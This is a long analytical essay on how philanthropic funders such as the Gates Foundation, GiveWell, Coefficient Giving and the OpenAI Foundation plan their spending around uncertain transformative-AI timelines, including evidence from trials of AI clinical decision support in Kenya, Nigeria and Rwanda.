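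This is some evidence that GiveWell can spend faster without lowering its standards much, but it comes from one of the easiest programmes to expand, because a charity that distributes nets can move to a district with slightly less malaria. In a hypothetical comparison by Berger and Favaloro, the first $10 million for net distribution is worth 1,100x and the next $10 million 1,000x. For research into malaria treatments, the value falls from 2,000x to 500x, because there may not be enough specialists to hire.

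Coefficient Giving is trying to create more opportunities for donors to give large sums. Its Launchpad Funds will pay up to $10 million to develop a plan for a new global health fund, and $10 million to $50 million or more to start one. It favours funds that could absorb at least $100 million from other donors within several years.

In its plans for 2027, GiveWell assumes that money will keep coming. It expects to grant more than $1 billion outside malaria that year and aims to give at least $2.5 billion for malaria between 2027 and 2032, an average of over $400 million a year. At that average, its 2027 grants would total about $1.4 billion, more than twice the $616 million it raised in its 2025 financial reporting year. If Coefficient Giving's surge in funding ends and new donors don't replace it, GiveWell will have a much larger research team and too little money for the grants it finds.

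## Why will the Gates Foundation close in 2045, and what does it expect of AI?

The Gates Foundation's decision to spend faster involves far more money than Coefficient Giving's, and AI influenced it much less. In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that the foundation would spend more than $200 billion over the next 20 years and close on 31 December 2045. Under its previous charter, it would have closed 20 years after his death. Gates was 69 when he made the announcement, so if he lives to 90, the old rule would have kept the foundation open until about 2065.

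Whatever Gates's reasons, the earlier closing date means less of the money depends on transformative AI arriving late. Spending evenly until 2045 would use about half of the money by the end of 2035, while spreading the same amount evenly until 2065 would use only about a quarter by then.

### Why did Gates choose 2045?

Gates writes in *My new deadline* that there are too many urgent problems for him to hold on to his money, and that he doesn't want to die rich. He admires Chuck Feeney, who believed wealthy people should give their fortunes away while alive. He also thinks the foundation can reach its goals sooner than he once expected, especially if it invests more in its main programmes and gives its partners more certainty. In its press release, the Gates Foundation (2025) attributed the new date to "urgency and opportunity".

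Rich countries were cutting tens of billions of dollars from their aid budgets when Gates made the announcement. He describes the cuts mainly as an obstacle, writing that no foundation can replace that much money and that the world won't eradicate polio without American funding. He had begun to reconsider the closing date a few years earlier, so the 2025 cuts can't have prompted him to do so, though they may have made him feel it was more urgent.

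AI had little influence on the decision to close in 2045. Gates mentions it as an example of fast technical progress and as a way to help teachers and improve services such as health care and farming advice. The press release lists AI and vaccines among the new tools that could save lives faster. Neither Gates nor the press release suggests that the foundation should finish its work before AI transforms the world.

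Gates treats AI as an opportunity, which is a weaker reason for spending quickly than a deadline would be. If better technology lets a dollar save twice as many lives in 2035, a donor might do more good by waiting. Gates can reply that somebody has to pay to develop the technology, and that waiting won't help the children who die in the meantime. According to his 2026 annual letter, deaths of children under five rose from 4.6 million in 2024 to 4.8 million in 2025, the first increase this century.

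### How fast will the foundation spend?

The foundation's budget for 2026 is $9 billion, the largest in its history. It had already committed to paying out $9 billion a year by 2026 when its trustees approved the 2023 budget, according to the timeline in its *Our story*, so it would probably have spent about the same in 2026 under the old charter, without the new closing date.

If the budget grows by about 1% a year from $9 billion, spending will total $200 billion by 2045. Annual spending would be nearly level, and could gradually decline after inflation. A funder worried about early AI would spend much more at the start. In the model from the previous section (η = 1 and no interest), a funder with $200 billion and 20 years would spend about $18 billion in the first year if it saw a 50% chance that the need for its money would end within ten years, and about $13 billion if it saw a 50% chance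 of that within 24 years.

The foundation may be able to afford a faster start. Its endowment was $92 billion in June 2026, according to Observer's *Bill Gates Is Spending $1 Billion to Keep A.I. From Widening the Global Divide* (2026). Beaty (2025), in *Bill Gates pledges remaining fortune to Gates Foundation*, valued Gates's pledge at $107 billion in May 2025. The two figures total about $200 billion before future investment gains, but they may overlap if Gates has transferred money since the pledge. At a 4% return, $200 billion would fund spending of nearly $15 billion a year for 20 years. Gates has promised "more than" $200 billion and says the exact amount will depend on markets and inflation.

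Finding enough good ways to use the money could be harder. The foundation had roughly 2,100 employees in 2023, according to The NonProfit Times' *Gates Foundation To Sunset, Close in 20 Years*, and it plans to cut up to 500 jobs over five years, nearly a quarter of that number. With fewer staff, it can still make larger grants to partners it knows well, but it would struggle to enter an unfamiliar field such as AI safety at short notice.

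Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, set out how it will use the money in a letter of February 2026. The foundation has three goals for 2045:

- no mother, baby or child dies of a preventable cause;
- the next generation grows up without deadly infectious diseases;
- hundreds of millions of people escape poverty.

The first two goals receive over 70% of the funding, which is at least $6.3 billion of the 2026 budget, and Suzman expects their share to grow.

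### What do Gates and Suzman expect of AI?

In his January 2026 letter, which Pringle (2026) reprinted in *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full*, Gates writes that there is no upper limit on how intelligent AI systems will get and that progress won't level off before they exceed human levels. He gives no date for AGI, but he thinks people are wrong to conclude from missed forecasts that it will never arrive.

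Gates named two main dangers for the next decade. One is that a group outside any government will use open-source AI to design a biological weapon, which he considers a greater risk than a natural pandemic. The other is job losses. He was still optimistic, and expected the world to enter an era of unprecedented progress within ten years.

By August he was much more worried. His essay that month, excerpted at length in Gates (2026), *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*, argues that many jobs will disappear permanently and that intelligent robots will start competing with people for some physical work by the end of the decade. NDTV's *Either Greatest Equaliser Or Worst Source Of Injustice* reports that he expects the disruption to spread through law, medicine, software and manufacturing within about ten years. He also raised the longer-term risk that AI systems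 will act in ways their designers didn't intend. In an interview for Fried (2026), *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, he said there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" if the world stayed on its current course.

In the essay, Gates wrote that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide but didn't expect one. In September, after the head of Anthropic called for a slowdown, Gates argued publicly that slower growth would leave more time to make sure the benefits outweighed the harm (Los Angeles Times, *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to improving global AI access*, 2026).

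Gates comes close to predicting transformative AI by the mid-2030s. He compares the change to the move from farming to office work, but expects it to take about a decade instead of several generations. If he is right, the foundation will have spent only about half of its money by then.

Suzman describes AI mainly as a tool for the work the foundation already does. In the Gates Foundation's February letter, he writes that it could revolutionise nearly every field the foundation works in and help limited resources go further. But he told Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*, that greater efficiency from AI couldn't make up for the billions governments had cut from global health funding.

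In September the foundation committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, teachers and farmers. At $500 million a year, that is between 5% and 6% of the 2026 budget, though Suzman expects the figure to grow. The foundation still plans to close in 2045.

### Which goals depend on AI arriving late?

If transformative AI arrives at the start of 2030 and the foundation spends $9 billion a year from 2026, it will have spent $36 billion by then, or 18% of the planned $200 billion. The remaining money will help nobody if AI then causes a catastrophe. If the world survives and AI greatly speeds up science, some of the foundation's earlier spending will prove far more useful than the rest.

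| Commitment | When it should produce results | Likely effect of AI arriving in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing vaccines and medicines | Now | Keeps most of its value |
| Lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV infection | Now, starting with pilots in South Africa and elsewhere | Keeps most of its value |
| Polio eradication | Within a few years | Keeps most of its value if finished by 2030 |
| Access to banking and digital finance | Programme ends in 2030 | Keeps some of its value |
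| M72, a tuberculosis vaccine | After the current trial, if it succeeds | Keeps much of its value for several years |
| Maths teaching in US schools | When pupils start work, mostly in the 2030s | Could lose much of its value |
| Crops that make their own fertiliser | 2036 or later | Research could lose most of its value |
| Malaria eradication | By 2045 | Research could lose much of its value, but nets and treatment would not |

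Vaccines are the safest part of the plan because a child whom a vaccine saves from measles in 2027 is alive in 2030 and may benefit from whatever AI brings. Lenacapavir also works quickly. Suzman told the Daily Maverick that it is more than 99% effective at preventing HIV, and the foundation is helping to pay for a generic version.

Crop research would lose much more of its value if AI arrived early. Suppose the foundation's work gets self-fertilising maize to farmers in 2038, ten years sooner than anyone else would have. If AI arrived in 2030 and could design the same crop within a year, and field trials and seed distribution took another six years, farmers would have it by 2037 without the foundation's research. A head start on the design could then bring the crop forward by a year at most, compared with ten years if AI arrived late. Money for trial sites and seed distribution would hold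 its value better, because those steps would cause most of the delay.

The tuberculosis vaccine, M72, is further along, having entered the last stage of human trials in 2024. Even if AI designed a better vaccine in 2030, that vaccine would still need human trials, regulatory approval and manufacturing. M72 could save many lives in the meantime.

Malaria eradication combines both kinds of spending. Gates thinks it will probably depend on new ways of reducing mosquito populations, which scientists still have to perfect. AI might perfect them first. But the programme also protects and treats people every year, and those benefits don't depend on meeting the 2045 target.

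Of the foundation's bets, maths teaching looks the worst if Gates's own forecast is right. Suzman justifies it partly by pointing out that pupils who pass algebra by the ninth grade, at about age 15, are far more likely to graduate, go on to college and earn enough to support a family. A pupil who passed in 2026 and went to college would start work in about 2033. Gates expects entry-level jobs to be among the first to disappear, and the new jobs to need skills that take many years to learn. Better maths might help a young person get one of the new jobs, but evidence from past graduates is a weak guide to how much it would help.

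The exposed programmes can still be worth funding if the chance of early AI is moderate. If AI arriving in 2030 would cancel 90% of the value of some crop research, a 20% chance of it arriving then lowers the research's expected value by 18%. An excellent project would still be worth funding, though a borderline one might not be. A 60% chance lowers the expected value by 54%, and the foundation should then probably move some of the money to trials, delivery or programmes that work sooner.

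Outsiders cannot easily tell how much money is at stake. The Gates Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* has no separate line for research and development, because the foundation regards innovation as part of everything it does. If a fifth of the budget goes to projects that pay off after 2035, they will receive about $7 billion by the end of 2029.

### Has the foundation planned for early AI?

The foundation doesn't appear to have published any analysis of how the arrival of transformative AI by 2030 would affect its goals. Gates's announcement and Suzman's letter both assume that the foundation's work will be needed until 2045 unless it succeeds sooner. Gates comes closest to describing an early arrival in his August essay, but there he argues for new government institutions, a tax on robots and other public policies, and doesn't reconsider the foundation's research or spending schedule.

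The foundation's leaders could defend the plan by arguing that AI won't help poor people automatically. In Hindustan Times' *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to help build and deliver equitable AI*, Gates describes a market failure in which companies build the best tools first for those most able to pay. If he is right, children could still be dying of malaria in 2035 despite extraordinary technology. The foundation's money would then be at least as useful as before, because it could pay to deliver treatments that AI had discovered. An AI boom might also give the foundation more to spend, since Gates says profits from his technology investments will go to it.

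This defence is reasonable if AI makes rich countries richer and changes little in poor ones. It doesn't help if AI causes a catastrophe, and it is weaker if governments share the wealth. The foundation can't rule out either outcome, and its present schedule leaves it over $160 billion to spend after 2029.

Suzman also told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that the foundation wants to be a "steady, predictable, and reliable" funder for the rest of its existence. A government that plans a vaccination programme around the foundation's money needs to know the money will still be there in five years. But the foundation could promise its partners stable budgets for delivery and still review its long-range research every two or three years. It already plans to end some programmes early and hand others over to partners.

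Another likely defence, found in the annual report, is that new treatments and crops can keep helping people for generations after the foundation closes. This is a strong argument for research if AI arrives late, but if AI arrives early, the argument applies only to discoveries that AI wouldn't soon have made anyway.

Critics can also object to what the foundation leaves out. Associated Press' *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B* notes that the foundation focuses more on spreading AI's benefits than on funding safeguards. Gates considers an AI-designed biological weapon a greater risk than a natural pandemic, and his foundation has extensive expertise in vaccines and outbreaks, yet none of its three goals mentions engineered diseases. Spending 5% of its 2026 budget on that problem would provide $450 million a year, about three times what Coefficient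 Giving had committed to biosecurity in 2026 by September.

Biosecurity groups might struggle to use that much new money well, and the foundation would have to take it from programmes that save lives now. Gates also seems to regard controlling AI mainly as a job for governments. He has promised to press lawmakers and AI companies himself, which costs the foundation little and could matter more than grants if they listen. A slowdown would also make the foundation's existing plan safer, because it could spend roughly another $100 billion before transformative AI arrived if that happened in 2040 instead of 2030.

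## Do AI projects in health and development hedge against both early and late AI?

The Gates Foundation's $1 billion for AI will mostly pay to bring today's AI to health workers, teachers and farmers. Coefficient Giving's June 2026 call for proposals, a much smaller effort, aims to prepare poor countries for AI far stronger than today's. For a funder that doesn't know when transformative AI will arrive, either kind of project is a *hedge* if it does well in the futures where the funder's other grants do badly. Deworming, for example, loses much of its value if transformative AI arrives early, so a hedge against that loss must be worth more if AI arrives early than if it arrives late. A project that is moderately useful whenever AI arrives is safe, but it doesn't make up for the loss.

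### Horizon 1000

The Gates Foundation and OpenAI committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support to Horizon 1000, a partnership that aims to reach 1,000 primary care clinics in Africa and the communities around them by 2028 (OpenAI, *Horizon 1000*, 2026). That averages $50,000 per clinic, though OpenAI doesn't specify in the announcement how much of it is cash.

The programme starts in Rwanda, and HLTH's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026) lists Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria as the next countries. According to Zawya's *Gates, OpenAI to drive AI adoption by health clinics* (2026), OpenAI provides the technology and expertise, while the Gates Foundation oversees the work with African governments. The tools will help staff prioritise patients, refer them elsewhere, plan follow-up visits and look up national guidelines. Gates hopes the tools will double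 the efficiency of health care, partly by removing paperwork. Rwanda has about one health worker for every 1,000 people, a quarter of what the World Health Organization recommends.

The partners don't appear to have published any results yet, such as how many clinics use the tools or whether patients are healthier. The best evidence on whether the programme will work comes from studies of similar tools elsewhere.

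### Fewer errors or healthier patients?

Two of the largest studies took place at Penda Health, a chain of 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. As an officer types notes, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which checks them for mistakes. A green signal means no concerns, a yellow one comes with advice, and a red one is a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

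*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared visits to clinicians who had the tool with visits to clinicians who didn't. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) tested the tool more strictly by randomly assigning 103 clinical officers to work with or without it.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested AI feedback on care plans at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with money from the Gates Foundation and the World Bank. For each patient, one of 21 health workers wrote a care plan and then revised it after reading an AI model's comments. A doctor examined and treated the same patient, and later judged the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

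| Study | Sample | Quality of care | Patients' health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | 39,849 visits | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | 3.8% not feeling better with AI, 4.3% without (could be chance) |
| Agweyu and colleagues | 9,691 patients | Odds of an appropriate treatment plan 71% higher | Treatment failed for 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without (no significant difference) |
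| Abaluck and colleagues | 660 patients | Little or no improvement, according to doctors who examined the patients | Not measured |

In their randomised Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues counted treatment as a failure if a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or came to harm within 14 days. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, they estimated that the tool led to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. They had planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

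One possible reason better notes didn't lead to better health is that about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure even without the tool. Clinicians also ignored much of its advice. A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases, and the panel thought 72% of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

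Reviewers often judge care by reading the notes, so a tool that improves the notes can seem to improve the care. In Nigeria, academic doctors read the notes for 59 selected patients and concluded that AI feedback had reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The doctors who had examined those patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could have been chance. Abaluck and colleagues point out that the examining doctors weren't necessarily right, because the academics may have better understood the long-term risks of high blood pressure.

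The health workers' opinions were a poor guide to whether the AI's suggestions were useful. They said the AI had helped them give better care in 95% of cases, but they were only slightly more likely than chance to choose the suggestions that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. After AI feedback, the number of tests that doctors considered useless rose from about 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

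Some benefits may be too rare or too slow for these studies to detect. A Kenyan clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had led her to refer a child who may need surgery and whose condition she would otherwise have missed. If a condition like that takes years to cause harm, missing it wouldn't count as a treatment failure after 14 days. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

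AI does better in studies that test answers than in studies that test care. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda and scored a sample of the answers from five AI models and local clinicians. The models gave better answers than the clinicians, even in Kinyarwanda, at less than a five-hundredth of the cost. LUMS, the university whose researchers ran a randomised trial of 58 physicians in Pakistan, reports that those using GPT-4o scored 71% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 43%.

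But when a model's answers are good on average, people can come to trust its bad ones too. The doctors in a second Pakistani trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Their accuracy still fell by 14 percentage points when a model confidently gave them the wrong diagnosis, according to KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026).

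### Preparing for much stronger AI

Coefficient Giving's funding call, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, offers $10–30 million for work on how AI could affect health and economies in poor countries. In it, the funder acknowledges that the vast majority of its work on health, science and growth isn't focused on transformative AI. The call excludes projects that use AI as a tool, which Coefficient Giving will keep supporting through its regular grants, and work on catastrophic risks, which another of its funds covers.

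One of its ideas is to build up clinical trials and drug regulation, since medicines that AI designs will still need testing and approval. Suppose AI discovers a drug in 2031 that could save 50,000 lives a year, but trials and approval in Africa would take six years. If a funder had already paid to build trial sites and train regulators, cutting the delay to four years, the drug would save 100,000 more lives.

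Other ideas concern how poor countries fund health care and welfare. If AI replaces call-centre staff and software contractors, governments could lose income tax just as more people need help. Coefficient Giving suggests a 12-to-18-month study in three or four countries of other taxes, including those on sales, digital services and income from capital. It also suggests placing a small team inside a government to redesign cash transfers so they can reach people who lose their jobs.

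The cheapest ideas would change how funders choose grants. For under $100,000, a researcher could study whether cost-effectiveness models should give health more weight relative to income, or whether they should favour work that AI won't soon speed up. Giving health more weight would favour malaria nets over deworming.

A small improvement in those models could pay for the whole call. Coefficient Giving's budget for GiveWell's recommendations is $1 billion, and making a budget of that size 1–3% more effective for a single year would be worth $10–30 million. The research would have to reach a conclusion that funders trust enough to act on, which is hard when nobody knows how AI will affect poor countries. Coefficient Giving says it is very unlikely to fund research without a clear path to impact.

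### What is each project worth if AI comes late, gradually or suddenly?

The table rates these projects in three futures. In the "late AI" future, transformative AI arrives after 2050. In the "gradual AI" future, it arrives in the early 2030s but takes 10 to 15 years to change life in poor countries. In the "sudden AI" future, it arrives in 2029 and changes life there within about two years, without causing a catastrophe. The ratings are rough judgements.

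| Project | Late AI | Gradual AI | Sudden AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant for clinic staff | Medium, if someone keeps updating it | Medium at first, then low as better tools replace it | Low after 2029 |
| Patient records, internet access and trained staff | High | High, because later tools need them | Medium |
| Clinical trial and regulatory capacity | Medium, because ordinary medicines also need it | Very high | High if ready by 2029, otherwise low |
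| Tax and social protection reform | Medium | High | High if ready by 2029, otherwise low |
| Research on funders' models | Low | High | High if funders act on it by 2029 |
| Deworming, for comparison | High | Medium | Low |

By this measure, an AI assistant isn't much of a hedge, because it loses value in the same futures as deworming. It can still be worth funding, because it helps patients this year even if something better replaces it in 2029. Trial capacity is a better hedge because it becomes more valuable if AI speeds up drug discovery, and it still helps if AI doesn't.

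Most of the preparatory projects will be useful mainly if AI arrives gradually. Grants from Coefficient Giving's call will last up to two years by default, so one that starts at the end of 2026 could run until the end of 2028. If transformative AI arrives suddenly in 2029, a government may have a good report on taxes but not yet have passed a new tax law. A funder worried about sudden AI should prefer projects that can finish quickly, such as changing its own models or improving a payment system that already reaches poor households.

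Penda's history suggests that some of the spending around an AI tool can remain useful after the tool is replaced. The company introduced electronic patient records in 2017. By 2020 it had added automatic reminders that used fixed rules instead of AI. Together with other improvements, these raised compliance with national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. Penda launched its first AI assistant in 2024 and a redesigned one in 2025, both using the same records. AI Consult works with any general-purpose model, so Penda can replace GPT-4o without rebuilding the whole system.

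Funders can lose this advantage by tying a project to one model. Grand Challenges, a Gates Foundation programme, once invited proposals for using "ChatGPT-4, or other credible sources with equivalent capability", a standard newer models have long since passed. A clinic that owns its records and can change suppliers can more easily benefit from the next model.

Staff training is a less certain investment. Penda's clinicians used the first AI assistant in only about 60% of visits, so the company redesigned it and encouraged them to use the new version. Staff who learn to check AI advice should be able to use that skill with better tools, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' own abilities. If the funding stopped and the tool disappeared, patients might be worse off than before. If transformative AI arrived suddenly, patients might get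 good advice directly from their phones, which would make much of the clinic's training and software unnecessary.

A hedge also has to do enough good on average to justify its cost. Suppose a funder thinks late AI has a 50% chance, gradual AI 30% and sudden AI 20%. A dollar for deworming does 10, 4 and 1 units of good in those futures, for an average of 6.4. A dollar for trial capacity does 4, 12 and 6 units, for an average of 6.8. If the chances are instead 70%, 20% and 10%, deworming averages 7.9 and trial capacity only 5.8. A project that does 5 units of good in every future is the safest choice, but it has the lowest average of the three in both cases.

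### Would companies pay for it anyway?

Agweyu and colleagues put the cost of running the AI model at $0.04 per patient, which AI companies or a related grantmaker, such as the OpenAI Foundation, could easily cover. If Horizon 1000 brings a tool to a clinic two years before a company would have, the programme adds only two years of benefits.

Gates replies that those years matter. In allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026), he warns that global health inequalities will deepen if Africa gets AI only after richer countries have benefited. This is a good reason to pay for what companies are likely to neglect, such as electricity, internet access and independent trials, but a weaker reason to pay for access to a model. The Rwandan test suggests that funders may not need to build models for local languages, because existing ones did only slightly worse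 in Kinyarwanda.

The objection hardly applies to most of the preparatory work, since AI companies have little reason to pay for a study of an African country's sales tax. Drug companies might pay for trial sites once AI has produced promising medicines, but by then it could be too late to avoid a delay.

### Do the suppliers benefit too much?

Charitable money could help OpenAI establish itself in African health systems. At $0.04 per patient, the fees for running the model would be only around $900,000 a year for 1,000 clinics that each see about 60 patients a day, as Penda's do. Relationships with health ministries and a system that is hard to replace could be worth much more to a supplier. The Gates Foundation could reduce this risk by requiring that clinics control their data and can switch to another company's model.

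Suppliers also have an interest in favourable research. All but one of the 18 people who wrote up the first Penda study worked for Penda or OpenAI. In that study, Korom and colleagues reported clear reductions in errors but no significant difference in how patients felt. Agweyu's team, led mostly by outside researchers, found better notes and plans but no clear effect on health, which is compatible with the first study. But a reader who saw only the figures on errors would expect more from Horizon 1000 than the evidence supports.

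### Does the money come from proven programmes?

GiveWell estimates that malaria nets prevent one death for about $4,100, so $50 million spent on nets would prevent roughly 12,000 deaths. The actual tradeoff is smaller, because part of the $50 million is OpenAI's technology and staff time, which can't be used to buy nets.

If Horizon 1000's clinics are as busy as Penda's and use the tools for two years, the programme costs about $1.10 per visit. If it prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 visits, each failure prevented costs about $220. The Kenyan trial recorded 196 treatment failures and six deaths. If the tools prevented deaths in the same proportion, each death prevented would cost about $7,000, which is more than with nets, but not hugely more.

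That figure is probably optimistic. The trial didn't show that AI prevents any deaths, and many rural clinics see fewer patients than Penda's. With a third as many visits, the cost would be about $21,000 per death prevented. But Penda had unusually careful quality checks, so the same tool might achieve more in a clinic with lower standards. The tool could also save money, as antibiotic costs in the trial were about $0.15 lower per patient with AI, nearly four times the cost of running the model.

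Horizon 1000 could settle much of this uncertainty. It can't equip 1,000 clinics at once, so the partners could choose at random which ones get the tools first and compare their patients with those at clinics still waiting. At Penda's pace, 1,000 clinics would see 100,000 patients in two days. Following up enough patients would be the main expense, but the results would show whether the tools are a better use of money than nets.

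## How do smaller and newer funders divide their money?

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, owns 26% of OpenAI, the company behind Horizon 1000's technology. Entrevue's *OpenAI finance la constitution de bases de données médicales* put that stake at $250 billion in September 2026, compared with about $180 billion for the Gates Foundation and its related assets at the end of 2025. But the OpenAI Foundation has barely begun to give its money away. It disbursed about $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

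### The OpenAI Foundation

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion for health and AI resilience, its name for work that helps society cope with AI's risks. In March 2026 its staff set a goal of investing at least $1 billion over the following year, about 0.4% of its $250 billion stake. By August the foundation said it was well on its way to that goal, but it still had a small team and was hiring for more than 20 roles, including a head of grant operations.

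The main grants and programmes it announced between April and October add up to about $755 million.

| Programme | Amount | When it is most useful |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and economic futures | $250 million | If AI changes work soon but gradually |
| AI resilience | Over $130 million | If AI becomes dangerous soon |
| Public health datasets | Over $125 million | If AI gets much better at biology |
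| AI for Alzheimer's disease | $100 million | If AI gets much better at biology |
| Access to hepatitis C treatment | $100 million | Whenever AI arrives |
| US community nonprofits | $50 million | With today's AI |

Health receives 43% of this money and resilience 17%. The figure for jobs comes from an interview that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) reports the community grants, which went to 163 organisations.

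This funder spreads its money across several causes, but the value of most of its health grants depends on AI in a way that the value of malaria nets doesn't. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, explain that AI can make discoveries in parts of mathematics without new data, while many medical breakthroughs will need more observations as well as better models. One of their grants, for $500,000, will help a nonprofit buy the records of bankrupt biotechnology companies so that researchers and AI systems can learn how drug approval works. Like the clinical trial sites in the previous section, such data would become more valuable if AI improved quickly. The hepatitis C grant is the clearest exception to this dependence on AI.

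The OpenAI Foundation gives no date for transformative AI. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the foundation's resilience programme, lists its priorities as biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. He chose them because the risks are large in the near term and the work can have an immediate effect. These priorities suit someone who expects transformative AI soon, but they would also make sense to someone who expects it in 2050, because today's AI systems already create some of these risks.

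### Specialists and advisers

EA Funds' new Transformative AI Fund is much smaller and more specialised. According to Giving What We Can's donor page, *Transformative AI Fund*, it opened in August 2026 and usually makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000 to individuals and new projects. The managers of the old Long-Term Future Fund handed over roughly $1 million, enough for about a dozen grants of $80,000. The case for the fund rests on the claim that AI systems "may soon match or exceed people on most cognitive work", but gives no date. EA Funds as a whole is more diversified, but its donors determine the split by choosing which fund to support.

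The Survival and Flourishing Fund also specialises, giving mostly to work on AI risk. It distributes tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Several recommenders each estimate how much good an applicant's next dollar would do, and how quickly that falls as the applicant gets more. A computer program then spends each recommender's budget a little at a time, always on the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most. This applies the rule of equal marginal returns separately to each recommender's estimates. The recommenders don't have to agree on when transformative AI will arrive, because each can base their estimates on a different date.

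Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds, concentrating on AI, biological and nuclear risks. Its portfolio depends less on transformative AI arriving early than the Transformative AI Fund's does, because a nuclear war in 2050 would be just as terrible whether or not AI had transformed the economy by then.

Founders Pledge is the most diversified of the four. Its members can give to climate work, global health or the prevention of catastrophes, and the $180 million it moved in 2025 reflects their choices more than any forecast of its own. In 2021 it set up a Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests money for use far in the future. Few donations depend more on transformative AI arriving late, though the fund could also benefit from early arrival if AI made its investments far more valuable.

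### How much money will AI shareholders give?

Donors who own shares in AI companies could soon give far more than any of these funders. In May, Ransohoff (2026) estimated in *The third wave of American philanthropy* that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees had about $370 billion for philanthropy. Spending 10% of that a year would come to $37 billion. Berger's often-quoted figure of $40 billion is not independent support for this estimate because, as The Next Web points out, he was essentially repeating Ransohoff's model.

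Her calculation multiplies each company's value by the share of it that charities own or donors have pledged. For Anthropic's founders, for example, she used a company value of $900 billion and assumed they held 13% of it. She counted 80% of that stake, or about $90 billion, because they had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

Anthropic has since listed on the stock market, selling shares at $83 each on 18 November, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The table shows Ransohoff's estimate updated with that price and the September figure for OpenAI.

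| Source of money | May 2026 | November 2026 | How soon donors can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | $250 billion | OpenAI has not listed |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $90 billion | $112 billion | Some shares from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Anthropic employees, with company matches | $60 billion | $66 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Did not exist | $70 billion | No timetable |
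| Total | $370 billion | About $500 billion | |

At 10% a year, $500 billion would provide $50 billion, more than five times the Gates Foundation's budget. Very little of it is cash yet. Existing shareholders sold only 23.65 million of the 980 million shares in the offering (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates*, 2026). They received about $2 billion, and the rest of the $81.3 billion went to Anthropic. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first trading day (Dina, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, 2026). OpenAI postponed its own listing, and its chief executive said it would be ill-advised to go public now (The Straits Times, *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday*, 2026). It may return to the idea in 2027.

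The founders' money is also the least certain. According to Anthropic's filing, the pledges are not legally binding, and their timing, amounts and recipients are undecided (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Employees' gifts are firmer, but many will sit in donor-advised funds. Fortune reports that American donors hold over $300 billion in such funds and pay out about a quarter of it a year. At that rate, the Anthropic employees' money would provide about $16 billion in the first year. But that rate is an average, and many accounts may pay out nothing.

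Short timelines may lead these donors to give faster than earlier ones did. In KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that a sense of "extreme peril" and great promise should push people with AI wealth to act more urgently. But he thinks few technology executives have given away everything they meant to.

### What happens to the money if AI stalls?

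A donor who holds AI shares will probably be richer if AI advances fast and poorer if it stalls. Donations that are bets on transformative AI arriving late, such as those for deworming, are worth most if AI stalls.

The value of Anthropic-related pledges has already moved with the company's share price. In late October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the founders' pledge at the latest private share price. Less than a month later, the public offering price made it worth $112 billion. The shares then fell from about $95 early on their first day of trading to $87.64 four days later. That drop reduced the value of the other Anthropic commitments by $12 billion, which is more than the Gates Foundation spends in a year.

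Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund depends even more heavily on the share price. It holds shares equal to 5% of the company, and Anthropic's board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in value above a baseline, reportedly the $83 offer price. At $124.50 a share, the fund could own 7% of the company, a stake worth about $148 billion and more than double the fund's value at the offer price.

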